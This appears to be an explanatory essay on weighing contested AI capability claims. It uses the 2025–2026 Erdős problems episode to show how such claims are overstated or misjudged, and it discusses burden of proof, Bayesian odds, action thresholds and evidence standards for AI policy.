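# How to judge a contested claim about AI capabilities when both sides are confident

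## What a capability claim says and who has to judge it

A capability claim is a statement that an AI system can, cannot, will or will never do a given thing. "This model solves research problems in mathematics" is one, and so is "no chatbot will ever do original science". Companies, investors, academics and columnists make such claims every week, usually very confidently, and governments and employers act on them. Most people who have to judge these claims lack the training or access to test them, so they must weigh conflicting accounts from people who know more than they do and often have something at stake.

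The dispute over the Erdős problems is a good first example because in mathematics we can usually find out who was right.

### Ten problems in October 2025

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed thousands of questions in his papers and letters, some trivial and some among the hardest in their fields. In 2023 the mathematician Thomas Bloom began to collect them on a website, which labels each one "open" or "solved". In October 2025 Mehtaab Sawhney, then at Columbia University, noticed that problem 339 looked too easy to still be open. He asked ChatGPT, which pointed him to a paper containing the answer, as Howlett recounts in *AI uncovers solutions to Erdős problems, moving closer to transforming math* (2026). Sawhney and Mark Sellke, a mathematician on leave at OpenAI, then used ChatGPT to find lost solutions to nine more problems and partial solutions to another eleven.

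eWeek's *Math-etic! GPT-5’s Math ‘Breakthrough’ Gets F-Minus for Hype* (2025) shows how "listed as open" became "previously unsolved" as the claim spread. On 12 October Sébastien Bubeck, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that GPT-5 was "superhuman at literature search" and had "solved" problem 339 (the quotation marks are his) by realising that someone had solved it twenty years before. Sellke wrote that it had identified ten problems "listed as open". Then Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, announced that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems".

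Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". He explained that GPT-5 had found papers he had not known about, and that "open" on his site meant only that he personally knew of no paper with a solution. Demis Hassabis, head of the rival company Google DeepMind, called the affair embarrassing. The post disappeared and OpenAI staff who had spread it apologised, according to *Did OpenAI’s latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?* (Nusca, 2025). Much of the trouble came from the phrase "found solutions", which The Decoder singled out as ambiguous because it can mean either working out a solution or looking one up.

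Even after the correction, the model had shown a real ability. It had found papers that Bloom, who keeps the list, had missed, and he called its literature searching useful and impressive. Some commentators drew a much broader conclusion from the blunder. *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check* (Olson, 2025) presented it as the latest sign that the company's path to superintelligent machines was "looking ever fuzzier".

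### What AI did with the same list in 2026

The next announcement was wrong too. Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, and Liam Price, who had studied some mathematics at college but left before finishing, spent December giving GPT-5.2 batches of Erdős problems. On Christmas morning Barreto posted a proof for problem 333 and wrote that, as far as the pair knew, this was the first time a language model had on its own resolved an Erdős problem that humans had not already resolved. A few hours later another user pointed out that Erdős had settled the question himself in a 1977 paper. Barreto admitted the mistake and said he had now fallen for this twice. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* reports that by 4 January 2026 he and Price had used GPT-5.2 Pro to solve problem 728, about when certain numbers divide others, and nobody could find an earlier proof.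 Tao, the best-known mathematician among the site's regulars, judged that AI had solved it "more or less autonomously", but noted that the literature contained similar results with similar proofs.

AI tools made real but rather modest progress through the spring. In January a team led by Google DeepMind reported that it had tried its system on 700 problems marked open. The system solved four and found forgotten solutions to nine. According to Howlett, AI tools had helped get about 100 problems marked as solved between October and February. Most of those solutions came from searching the literature, but in at least two cases a model had built an original proof with little human input. In May a second DeepMind team reported that its agent had resolved 9 of 353 open problems, for a few hundred dollars each.

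Then, on 20 May 2026, OpenAI announced a much more significant result. It concerns how many pairs of points can lie exactly one unit apart when *n* points are placed on a flat sheet. Points in a row give *n* − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2*n*. In 1946 Erdős found that a rescaled grid does a little better, with n^(1 + C/log log n) pairs for some constant *C*. That exponent approaches 1 as *n* increases, because log log *n* grows without limit, and Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do essentially better. An unreleased OpenAI model disproved this by constructing, for infinitely many values of *n*, arrangements with at least n^(1 + δ) pairs, where δ is a positive number that stays fixed as *n* grows. Will Sawin of Princeton soon showed that δ can be 0.014.

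The method surprised people as much as the answer. Erdős's grid uses the Gaussian integers, which are numbers of the form *a* + *bi* where *a* and *b* are whole numbers. The model replaced them with more complicated number systems whose richer symmetries produce many more differences of length one, and it used known tools from algebraic number theory to show that suitable systems exist. OpenAI (2026) says that it had not trained the model specifically for mathematics or aimed it at this problem, and that staff were running it on a collection of Erdős problems. The conjecture that most specialists believed is false, but the exact growth rate is still unknown because the best upper bound, from 1984, is of order n^(4/3).

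OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, published on 1 August, included solutions to three more Erdős problems, 146, 180 and 183. That month Bloom chose the 68 conjectures he thought hardest and most interesting from the 652 problems still open, for a test run by the research organisation Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) records that 17 of the 68 had been solved by 29 October, many of them in a single OpenAI release of over 700 proofs.

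Olson's inference was wrong. AI produced an original solution to an Erdős problem less than three months after the column appeared, and a historic one seven months after. An announcement can be false because an executive misread a colleague's post, but that mistake is almost no evidence of how fast the models are improving.

Weil was wrong rather than early, even though later models proved other theorems. He was describing what GPT-5 had done with ten particular problems by a certain weekend in October, and people had already published solutions to those ten. A reader who believed the post in October would have been just as wrong if the unit distance proof had appeared the next morning.

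### Four kinds of capability claim

The episode was confusing partly because people use the same few verbs, especially "can", for statements that need quite different evidence.

| Kind of claim | Example | True if | False if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single success: it did this once | GPT-5.2 Pro solved problem 728 | The case is real | The case collapses on inspection |
| Reliability: it does this regularly | The model solves most problems on this list for $300 each | The success rate on the stated tasks, under the stated conditions, reaches the stated level | The rate falls short |
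| Dated forecast: it will do this by a date | A major journal will publish such a proof in 2026 | The event happens in time | The date passes without it |
| Never: no AI will do this | No language model will ever prove anything new | An argument shows the thing to be impossible | One real case turns up |

A claim of a **single success** needs only one case, so it depends on describing that case correctly. Weil's ten cases failed because the post implied that the AI had worked out answers it had actually looked up. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) re-examined DeepMind's nine resolved statements and found that they covered seven problems, of which the agent had unambiguously resolved four. The others depended on how one reads the question, or were settled only in part or as a variant. Over the Thanksgiving weekend of 2026, a volunteer platform reported 2,616 open problems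 solved, with every proof checked by computer. Tom's Guide's *AI agents reportedly solved more than 2,600 math problems in a weekend* points out that a correct proof may answer a question that someone translated wrongly into the checker's language, and that the platform keeps separate categories for such cases and for results already known.

One failed example doesn't refute a broader claim about capability. When someone found the 1977 paper on problem 333, that refuted the claim that GPT-5.2 had solved the problem first, but not the claim that it could solve some open Erdős problem, which proved true ten days later.

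**Reliability.** Calculating a success rate requires the number of attempts, which announcements seldom include. Adamczewski and Bloom quote Terence Tao's complaint from a lecture in the summer of 2026: "Successes are announced and failures are not." They tried to do better by giving five models one try at each of the 68 conjectures, with $300 and 72 hours per try. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra resolved two, or 3 per cent, and the other four models resolved none. In looser follow-up runs with bigger budgets, Astra resolved five of the 68 at least once. It succeeded on problem 74 in six attempts out of six and on problem 548 in one out of three, while 172 completed attempts on 56 of the other conjectures resolved none of them.

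Astra is reliable on problem 74, but in August 2026, at that price, it was not reliable on Bloom's list as a whole. A success rate applies only to a particular set of tasks, budget and date, and quoting it without them changes the claim. The choice of tasks matters most. Bloom had earlier criticised people for using the whole Erdős list as a yardstick, because many of the problems that AI had solved were obscure and needed only slight changes to well-known techniques. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI sorted the results in its big October release into 372 groups and said that it had given the model about 4,000 problems. If each group counts as one problem, the model solved roughly one in eleven, but that rate means little without knowing how hard the 4,000 problems were.

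A **dated forecast** can't be checked when it is made, but it is easy to check later if the speaker has named an event and a deadline. Several mathematicians told Howlett in February that 2026 would be the year in which proofs with an acknowledged AI contribution first passed peer review at major journals. The first such paper would confirm this forecast, and nothing can refute it until the year ends. The same article also said that AI was "still nowhere near" solving major open problems, which implies a forecast with no date, although it is phrased as a report on the present. Most readers would have taken "nowhere near" to mean years, but the unit distance result came fourteen weeks later.

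Tao's position in October 2025 shows the opposite hazard, that a description of current tools can be mistaken for a prediction. Tao held that AI's most immediate use in mathematics was speeding up chores such as literature search, and that it had made only isolated progress on hard problems. This was a fair description of the tools at the time, but Tao did not predict that AI would remain limited to such chores.

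One real case is enough to refute a claim that AI can never do something, but no number of failures can prove it, since the next attempt may succeed. Proving it takes an argument that the thing is impossible. Alan Turing gave such an argument in 1936, when he proved that no program can decide for every other program whether it will eventually stop. Few claims about what AI can never do come with a comparable argument.

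Claims that AI can never do something also tend to be worded with "only" or "just". Olson wrote that GPT-5 had simply scraped answers off the internet and regurgitated them. That is roughly right about the ten answers, but applied to language models in general it would imply that they never produce a new proof, which problem 728 refuted in January. The claim that AI can never be original is harder to test because the verdict depends on what "original" means. The number theorist Arul Shankar thought the unit distance proof did show originality, and credited current models with "original ingenious ideas". Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's own work in mathematics, was more reserved about the same proof, saying in Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* that the model "did not invent something fundamentally new". If the parties don't agree on a definition beforehand,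 either of them can change the standard after seeing the result.

Many disputes that look like disagreements about facts come from a mismatch between these kinds. In the August test, again, someone might say that AI can solve open problems worthy of a high-level journal. This is true if "can" means having done it at least once, because Astra did it twice under controlled conditions. Someone else might say that AI cannot solve such problems, since it failed on 66 out of 68. This is also true if "can" means doing it reliably, as when we say that a plumber can fix a boiler. Both speakers are relying on the same results, but they mean different things by "can", so they could keep contradicting each other without either saying anything false.

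A remedy that often works is to rewrite the claim so that it names the system, the deed and the kind. Weil's post then becomes "GPT-5 located published solutions to ten problems that Bloom's list marked open", a statement nobody disputed in October 2025.

### Promoter, critic and judge

The promoter of a capability claim is the side that affirms it, and the critic is the side that denies or doubts it. Neither word implies bad faith, and the same person can promote one claim and criticize another. Bloom was the critic of Weil's claim. Seven months later, he was one of the nine mathematicians who set out a shorter, human-checked version of the unit distance disproof in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, by Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026), which makes him a promoter of that claim. Hassabis mocked OpenAI's claim about Erdős problems, and he leads a company that makes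 capability claims too.

The judge is anyone who has to form a view but can't settle the matter alone, such as a reader, an official drafting a rule or a journalist with a deadline. Experts are often in this position too. Price, whose prompting helped to solve several Erdős problems, has said that he lacks the mathematics to verify what the models give him, so he has to rely on others to judge his results. On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced that its model had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, which is part of one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* describes how the company left the 1,147-page proof with a committee of five physicists. Until the committee releases it, even a professor who has spent a career on the subject has to judge the claim without checking the proof, though with more knowledge than most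 people.

### Confidence, accuracy and how far to move

Confidence is how sure a speaker is or sounds, while accuracy is whether the claim is true. In the Erdős story, confidence was a poor guide to accuracy. Weil made a false statement with an exclamation mark, and Barreto made one with the careful qualifier "to the best of our knowledge". The flat "nowhere near" of February looked wrong within months. Language models add another difficulty because their failed proofs read much like their good ones. Lauren Williams, a Harvard mathematician who helped to set a public test for AI in February 2026, told Howlett that a model would offer a solution 90 per cent of the time and sound confident about it. Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, glanced over many of the purported proofs circulating that week and found them largely bogus, though a few looked as if they might be correct.

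A speaker is well calibrated if the claims they give an 80 per cent probability come true about 80 per cent of the time, and likewise for every other level of confidence. Calibration can only be judged over many claims, so a single right or wrong one is weak evidence about how well calibrated a speaker is.

A judge also needs some way to decide how far a piece of evidence should move them. The standard tool is Bayes' rule, which is easiest to use with odds:

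posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior is the probability the judge gives the claim before considering the new evidence. A prior of 20 per cent is 1 to 4 when written as odds. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. The posterior odds are the judge's odds for the claim after considering the evidence.

One example is the claim, in the first week of January 2026, that no human had previously solved problem 728. Several AI "firsts" had already turned out to be old results, so suppose a judge starts at odds of 1 to 4 that the claim is true. The site's regulars then search the literature for a week and find nothing. If the result is new, they were certain to find nothing. If an old paper exists, suppose they would miss it one time in ten, which is plausible given that the paper on 333 surfaced within hours.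 The likelihood ratio is 1 divided by 0.1, or 10, so the posterior odds are 10 to 4, or about 71 per cent. The same evidence takes a critic who began at 1 to 99 to only 9 per cent, and a promoter who began at even odds to 91 per cent. Both give the evidence the same weight but remain confident in opposite conclusions, and they would save time by noticing that they disagree only about the prior.

The rule also shows where Olson's column goes wrong. A blunder like Weil's was about as probable if original AI proofs were a few months away as if they were decades away, because there would be overexcited executives either way. The ratio of the two probabilities is therefore close to 1, and multiplying by it barely changes the odds. Someone might object that a model on the verge of original proofs would surely have produced one among those ten answers, which would lower the ratio. But Sawhney and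 Sellke had been asking the model for papers, so the lack of an original proof is weak evidence that it couldn't produce one.

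## Who has to prove what, and how strong the proof must be

When two people start from different priors and neither can persuade the other, they often argue about who has to prove their case. The promoter says that AI has been improving for years, so anyone who expects it to stop must explain why. The critic says that anyone who claims a remarkable capability must demonstrate it. Each is trying to place the burden of proof on the other. The party who bears this burden must supply evidence, or the other side's position stands. To state the burden fully, you have to specify who bears it and how much evidence is enough.

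### From the courtroom to ordinary argument

Lawyers have worked out the idea of a burden of proof in most detail. *Burdens Of Persuasion And Proof In Everyday Argumentation* (Walton and Macagno, 2010) explains that the term covers two duties in the common law. The burden of persuasion is the duty to convince the court by the end of the trial, and it stays with the same party throughout. The burden of production is the duty to put forward some evidence on an issue, and it can pass back and forth between the parties. If the party that bears it produces nothing, the judge may rule against that party without leaving the matter to the jury.

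How strong the proof must be depends on the kind of case. In most American civil suits, the plaintiff needs a preponderance of the evidence, which means a more convincing case than the other side's, regardless of how many witnesses each calls. Some civil cases require clear and convincing evidence, and a criminal prosecutor must prove guilt beyond a reasonable doubt.

The English logician Richard Whately applied the idea to argument in general in his *Elements of Rhetoric* of 1828. He wrote that a presumption in favour of a view means that the view stands until someone gives a sufficient reason against it, not that it is probably true. Walton (1988), in *Burden of Proof*, retells Whately's warning that a person with the presumption on their side is like an army in a strong fort, which will lose if it marches out to fight in the open. Walton gives the example of a politician who asks why the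 government has aimed "savage and unacceptable" cutbacks at his constituents. A minister who replies by describing the retraining programme has left those adjectives unchallenged, when he could have asked the questioner to justify them. A reporter who asks a company why its models have stopped improving has likewise built into the question the claim that they have stopped.

Putting the burden of proof on the other side helps win debates, which is why promoters and critics of AI both want to do it. It doesn't help a judge find out who is right.

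Walton and Macagno borrow a more useful example from John Henry Wigmore, an American authority on the law of evidence. A wants M to invest in his property, and B wants M to keep his money. M will invest only if he learns that the property is profitable. If M stays in doubt, he won't invest, so B gets what he wanted even if B never argued for it. Wigmore called the burden of proof "the risk of nonpersuasion", and here A bears that risk.

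Who bears the burden of proof depends on what the judge will do if nobody persuades them, not on whether promoters or critics are generally more trustworthy. Suppose the judge is a hospital considering a system that reads X-rays. The vendor bears the burden because the hospital won't buy the system if it remains in doubt. If the hospital has already installed the system and will keep using it unless someone shows that it misses tumours, the critic bears the burden, although the claim about the system is the same.

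### Whether a discussion needs a threshold

In 2007 the psychologists Ulrike Hahn and Mike Oaksford objected that theorists of argument had adopted this legal idea too hastily.

1. A burden of proof needs a standard, meaning a level of support at which the party has done enough.
2. Courts need such a level because they have to decide: the defendant goes to prison or goes home.
3. People in a discussion often want only to raise or lower someone's degree of belief in a claim.
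4. For that purpose it need not matter whether the belief passes any particular level.
5. So a discussion of that kind needs no burden of proof in the legal sense.

The judge of problem 728 in the previous section went from 20 per cent to 71 per cent after searching the literature fruitlessly for a week. That change was large and reasonable. A change from 5 per cent to 34 per cent would have been just as reasonable, even though it crosses no threshold that anybody cares about.

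Walton and Macagno reply that ordinary argument has the same underlying structure as a trial. They distinguish a global burden from local burdens. The global burden covers the whole exchange and consists of the participants, the thesis and the standard of proof. Local burdens arise as people make and challenge particular points. People seldom explicitly agree on a thesis or a standard, but Walton and Macagno think context usually supplies them. Their main argument is that we couldn't identify bad reasoning without a global burden. For instance, we can't call a remark irrelevant unless we know what the speaker was supposed to be proving. They accept that some kinds of talk, such as negotiation, have no global burden.

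The reply shows that a discussion needs a subject, but offers much weaker support for the claim that it needs a threshold. A remark is relevant if it ought to change the probability of the claim, whether or not anyone has set a level for that probability to reach. Wigmore's investor, the reply's best example from outside the courtroom, is in the same position as a court because he has to decide what to do with his money. Hahn and Oaksford seem right about discussions that end in an opinion, and Walton and Macagno about those that end in a decision.

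Dare and Kingsbury (2008), in *Putting the Burden of Proof in Its Place*, make nearly the same distinction, based on the purpose of an exchange. They argue that courts put protecting rights ahead of finding the truth. For example, a New Zealand court dismissed a cannabis charge against the campaigner Chris Fowlie because the search was illegal, even though police had found the drug in his pocket. Where people mainly want the truth, Dare and Kingsbury hold that everyone who makes a claim owes reasons for it and that, with a few exceptions, neither side should win by default.

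Dare and Kingsbury illustrate the damage with stomach ulcers. In 1983 two Australian doctors, Barry Marshall and Robin Warren, began to report evidence linking ulcers to a bacterium, while specialists blamed excess acid. The Australian Gastroenterology Society rejected eight of the 67 submissions for its annual meeting that year, including Marshall's. A controlled trial clearly showed the bacterium's role in 1988, but the US National Institutes of Health didn't endorse antibiotics as the default treatment until 1994. Dare and Kingsbury think doctors had placed too heavy a burden of proof on the new theory. That is plausible, but we remember this case because the outsiders were right. Nobody keeps a comparable record of the wrong theories that the same caution kept out of hospitals, so the case shows that a heavy burden of proof can do harm, but not that it does more harm than good.

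Still, it seems natural that some people should have to speak first. If you say that dinosaurs are extinct, nobody asks you for evidence, but someone who denies it will probably be asked. Aijaz, McKeown-Green and Webster (2012), in *Burdens of Proof and the Case for Unevenness*, explain this by distinguishing a duty to possess evidence from a duty to provide it. When everybody only wants the truth, both sides have the same duty to possess evidence, since whatever raises the probability of a claim lowers the probability of its denial by the same amount. The duty to provide evidence can still fall on one side, because hearing from the person with something new to say saves time.

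AI companies often have evidence they haven't shared. OpenAI's staff may have excellent reasons to believe in their Yang–Mills proof, but while the committee of physicists holds it, outsiders have little more than the announcement. A judge can consistently think that the company is entitled to its confidence without yet being confident in the proof.

### "Extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence"

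In a 1979 book and a 1980 television series, the astronomer Carl Sagan popularized the rule that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. The sociologist Marcello Truzzi had published almost the same words a little earlier, and David Hume had proposed a similar idea in the eighteenth century. Sagan never said how much evidence counts as extraordinary, so people can use the rule to dismiss any claim they dislike.

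Bayes' rule gives a precise meaning to the maxim that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. An extraordinary claim has a low prior probability, and extraordinary evidence has a high likelihood ratio. If a claim has a prior of 1 per cent, or odds of 1 to 99, evidence with a likelihood ratio of 99 raises its probability to 50 per cent. Raising it to 90 per cent, or odds of 9 to 1, requires a ratio of 891.

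| Prior | Likelihood ratio needed to reach 50% | Likelihood ratio needed to reach 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 999 | 8,991 |
| 1% | 99 | 891 |
| 10% | 9 | 81 |
| 50% | 1 | 9 |

Several modest pieces of evidence can together reach a ratio of 891, because their ratios multiply if they are independent. Three pieces with a ratio of 10 each make 1,000, enough to raise the claim's probability from 1 per cent to 91 per cent. Three newspapers that repeat one press release are not independent, so they count as one piece of evidence.

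The evidence also doesn't have to be of an unusual kind. Suppose that a lottery has ten million tickets and that a newspaper misprints the winning number one time in a thousand, with every wrong number equally likely. If the paper reports that ticket 4,271,338 has won, a reader can be 99.9 per cent sure of it. The prior probability was only one in ten million, but the chance of the paper printing that number by mistake was about one in ten billion. A friend who says he has won the lottery is much less believable, because people joke about winning far more often than they win. A company's announcement of an AI breakthrough is more like the friend's claim than the newspaper's report, because errors in announcements tend towards impressive results instead of being spread evenly over everything a model might have done.

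The journalist Christopher Hitchens offered a blunter rule, now called Hitchens's razor: "What can be asserted without evidence can also be dismissed without evidence." The rule saves a lot of time, but dismissing an assertion only returns you to your prior, which may be high. If a stranger with no evidence tells you that next year's models will do better on some coding test than this year's, you can ignore the stranger and still think the prediction is likely to be true. The razor also applies to an unsupported assertion that AI will never do something.

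### Which of the two claims is extraordinary

The arithmetic is easy to agree on, and it settles very little by itself, because everything in the table depends on the first column.

In *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021), Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, estimated a better than 10 per cent chance that by 2036 AI would be able to automate essentially all the human work needed to speed up science and technology, and about a 50 per cent chance by 2060. People commonly reacted that such predictions were too wild. He proposed treating this objection as a claim about the prior, meaning that some simple way of looking at the question makes the conclusion improbable, whatever the detailed arguments. For example, a founder who says their start-up will be the next Google may have a good business plan, but very few of the millions of start-ups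 become that successful.

There are several simple ways to set a prior for claims about AI, and they give different answers. Karnofsky also claimed that ours may be the most important century of all. If humanity's past and future together contain between 1,000 and 100,000 centuries, the prior for any one of them being the most important is between 0.1 and 0.001 per cent. Over the last two hundred years the world economy has grown by a few per cent a year, which gives no reason to expect explosive growth. But over several thousand years growth has mostly accelerated, and one projection of that longer trend has growth exploding between 2043 and 2065.

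Another way to set a starting probability is to count failed attempts. Under Laplace's rule of succession, the simplest method, the chance of success after *N* failures in a row is 1/(*N* + 2) on the next try. If the attempt to build such an AI began in 1956, there had been 65 years of failure by 2021, which gives a chance of 1 in 67 for the following year and about 19 per cent for the following fifteen. If it began with civilisation 10,000 years ago, the chance for those fifteen years is 0.15 per cent. A judge who starts at 19 per cent needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 4 to reach even odds, while one who starts at 0.15 per cent needs a ratio of nearly 670.

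A report from Karnofsky's own organisation used a more refined version of this method and estimated 8 per cent by 2036, with a range from 1 to 18. The report also found that the starting date matters less if you count researchers' time or computing power instead of years, because so much of both is recent. So the 0.15 per cent figure depends on counting a year of the Bronze Age the same as a year of the 2020s, which is hard to defend.

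The Erdős problems show how a prediction that nothing will happen can become the extraordinary one. By Laplace's rule, a conjecture on Bloom's list of 68 that has been open for fifty years has a 1 in 52 chance, or about 2 per cent, of being settled in the next year, so a promoter who expects AI to settle it soon is making a bold claim. But a quarter of that list was settled in roughly three months of 2026. If a quarter of the remaining problems were settled in each of the next four quarters, the conjecture would have a 68 per cent chance of being settled within the year, and the critic who expects it to stay open would have to justify that prediction. Neither figure deserves much trust, because the problems settled first were probably the easier ones, and fifty years of human failure is weak evidence about a new kind of solver.

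A critic who says "progress will stop here" also needs a reason to think it will stop now. Trends do end, and this one may, but it could end next month or in ten years. A promoter who says "within two years" needs a reason for that date too.

It helps if both sides replace "the burden of proof is on you" with a stated prior and the reason for it, such as "my prior is 2 per cent, because I am counting the years since Erdős asked the question". People can still choose a convenient prior, but others can see the choice and criticise it. Karnofsky sensibly cautions against rejecting every claim that sounds wild or lacks an expert consensus. Someone who does this will usually be right, but will miss the cases where something wild is happening.

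Experts' priors seem to explain much of their disagreement about AI's impact. They disagree by a factor of 1,000, according to Robert Wiblin's interview with Ajeya Cotra, recorded in October 2025. Cotra, who now works at METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, had noticed that people's views of the risk correlate closely with how much they expect AI to speed up science and technology. These experts can all read the same papers, so differences in published evidence probably account for only a small part of that factor.

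### "Not shown" and "cannot"

Truzzi spent much of his career among people who investigate the paranormal. In 1976 he helped found an American sceptics' committee, but he left about a year later, after its council passed a vote of no confidence in him. He had come to think many of his colleagues were not really sceptics, because they had decided paranormal claims were false before investigating them. He called this pseudo-scepticism.

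Truzzi's 1987 account applies well beyond claims about ghosts. He held that a person who makes a claim bears the burden of proving it. A sceptic who says only that the claim has not been proved makes no claim and has nothing to prove. But a critic who says that the claim is false, or that a particular error produced the result, has also made a claim and must support it. Walton and Macagno call the first situation a dissent, in which one party has a thesis and the other merely doubts it, and the second a dispute, in which each party has a thesis.

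A critic who says "OpenAI hasn't shown that its Yang–Mills proof is correct" is dissenting, and can defend that position by pointing out that the public can't read the proof. If the critic says "The proof is wrong", that is a dispute, and the critic needs evidence such as a mistaken step. The user who disputed Barreto's claim about problem 333 met this burden by producing the 1977 paper.

A critic who says "cannot" and a promoter who says "can" both need reasons that fit the confidence they express, but the critic may need less evidence. If the promoter's claim is very improbable to begin with, such as that a chatbot will cure ageing within days, the critic needs little further evidence to reject it. A critic who is 95 per cent sure that a system cannot do something is giving a probability of at most 5 per cent to the claim that it can, and should be able to say where that figure comes from.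 Both sides tend to blur the difference between a strong claim and a weaker one. A critic may write "it can't" in a headline and retreat to "nobody has shown that it can" under questioning, and a promoter may similarly retreat from "will" to "might".

### Believing a claim and acting on it

Someone who only has to form an opinion can leave a claim at "not shown" indefinitely, but someone who has to act can't, because doing nothing is one of the options and may be the more harmful one. Walton gives the example of a man who picks up a gun without knowing whether it is loaded. He should handle it as if it were loaded, even though he has no evidence that it is.

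A short calculation shows when to act on a claim that may be false. Let *p* be the probability that the claim is true, *C* the cost of acting needlessly, and *L* the loss from failing to act when the claim is true. If you act, you waste *C* whenever the claim is false, so your expected loss is (1 − *p*) × *C*. If you don't act, your expected loss is *p* × *L*. Acting is better when *p* × *L* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *C*, which works out as

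*p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*)

The right-hand side is the action threshold, and it yields the familiar legal standards. In a civil suit, wrongly taking £10,000 from the defendant is about as bad as wrongly denying it to the plaintiff, so *C* equals *L* and the threshold is 50 per cent, the preponderance of the evidence standard. Dare and Kingsbury cite the saying that it is better for a hundred guilty people to go free than for one innocent person to go to jail. Taken literally, this means *C* is 100 and *L* is 1, so the threshold for convicting is 99 per cent.

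Suppose an electricity company hears a claim that a new AI model can break into the software that runs its substations. Upgrading the software needlessly would cost £1 million, and failing to upgrade it if the claim is true would cost £20 million. The company should therefore upgrade if the probability that the claim is true is above 1/21, or about 5 per cent. If the claim's promoter puts that probability at 60 per cent and its critic puts it at 10 per cent, the company should upgrade in either case, so it doesn't have to work out who is right.

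The same company may also be deciding whether to let the model run the substations without human supervision. Here the costs are reversed. Trusting a system that isn't up to the job could cost £20 million, while failing to trust one that is would waste perhaps £1 million in salaries, so the company should rely on the model only if the probability that it is capable enough is above 20/21, or about 95 per cent. A manager who thinks this probability is 60 per cent should therefore defend against the model but not rely on it. These choices are consistent because the two decisions have different thresholds.

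*L* must include only the losses that acting would prevent. If the upgrade would stop only a quarter of the damage, *L* falls from 20 to 5 and the threshold rises to 17 per cent. It then does matter whether the promoter or the critic is right. People who cite the size of a possible disaster often skip this step.

### What governments should accept as evidence

The formula gives uncomfortable results when *L* is enormous. If failing to act could end humanity, the threshold drops almost to zero, and almost any story about AI seems to justify almost any precaution. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, compare this with Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because even a tiny chance of eternal hell outweighs everything else. They are writing about the risk that AI will wipe out humanity, which is broader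 than any single capability claim but depends on several.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue that a government restricting people's freedom must be able to explain why in terms that reasonable people can't simply reject, whereas a private person can act on a hunch. A forecaster whose estimate of the risk of extinction from AI guides policy must therefore justify that estimate. They consider three possible justifications and find each inadequate. Past cases don't help, because none is similar enough to extinction by AI. A theory could support an estimate, as it partly does for asteroids, where physicists can extrapolate from thousands of small impacts to rare large ones, but nobody has such a theory of AI. The third is the forecaster's own judgement, which they describe as a guess.

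In a 2022 tournament, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 per cent, and a quarter of the experts put it at 12 per cent or more. The median superforecaster, a generalist with a record of accurate forecasts in past tournaments, put it at 0.38 per cent. If a government acted only when the estimated risk reached 5 per cent, it would act on the guesses of the more worried experts but not on the median guess of either group. With a threshold of 0.1 per cent, it would act on both medians.

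Good track records don't solve the problem either, because a forecaster can have a superb record on elections and wars and still exaggerate the probability of rare disasters a thousandfold. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a forecaster who is perfect except that she never gives any event a probability below 1 per cent. Under a standard scoring method, it would take something like a hundred million forecasts to show that she was worse than a perfect one.

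Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the burden of evidence is "asymmetric" and lies on those who want to restrict AI development. They say governments should choose policies that make sense across a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. A reader replied beneath the essay that if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident, as they say they are, that restrictions would probably increase it. The reader also asked why policies shouldn't have to do some good if the risk is high.

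The reader has a point. A government that declines to use any number still either acts or doesn't, and if it cares about the consequences, its inaction makes sense only if the probability is below the threshold. But the claim about legitimacy still holds. Coercing people for reasons one can't explain to them is itself a harm, and one can count it in *C*, as the criminal law does. This raises the threshold for a ban or a moratorium, possibly by a lot, but has little effect on the threshold for measures that coerce hardly anyone.

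Cotra has more sympathy for this essay than most people who share her fears about AI. In 2026 she compared science to a court, which excludes rumours and impressions of the defendant's character even though they may be good evidence in the Bayesian sense. Science is similarly strict, and this makes it slow. Svante Arrhenius estimated in 1896 how much carbon dioxide from human activity would warm the planet, and Cotra reckons that something like a scientific consensus took about another eighty years. But the strictness also gives society a body of findings with likelihood ratios so large that people can agree on them whatever their priors. Cotra disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about how dangerous AI is, but she suspects that if governments relaxed their standards of evidence, the result would more likely be bans on vaccines than thoughtful rules for AI.

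She worries that these standards "have a serious chance of getting us killed" in the case of AI, because the technology changes faster than researchers can study it. In 2025 METR published a randomised trial in which AI tools from early that year seemed to make experienced programmers slightly slower. When her colleagues tried to study the tools of late 2025, the design broke down because programmers didn't want to risk having to do their normal work without AI, so they dropped out or changed which tasks they worked on. The first result was out of date before anyone could produce an equally careful one about the newer tools.

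The breakdown of that trial was itself evidence. Programmers who refuse to work without a tool at least believe that it helps them, though participants in the first trial believed that too and were mistaken. A court could reasonably exclude such evidence, but an official deciding whether to pay for a better study could reasonably consider it, because a needless study costs little.

Cotra still thinks researchers can build enough of a consensus to support serious technical standards in time, partly because there is now so much AI behaviour to study. Her proposals in the interview with Wiblin include early-warning systems and transparency requirements for AI companies. If a reporting rule does 1 unit of harm when it is needless and prevents 50 when the danger is real, it is worth adopting once the probability of danger exceeds about 2 per cent. A halt to development that would do as much harm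 when needless as it would prevent when needed requires a probability above 50 per cent.

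## Showing that a system can, and showing that it cannot

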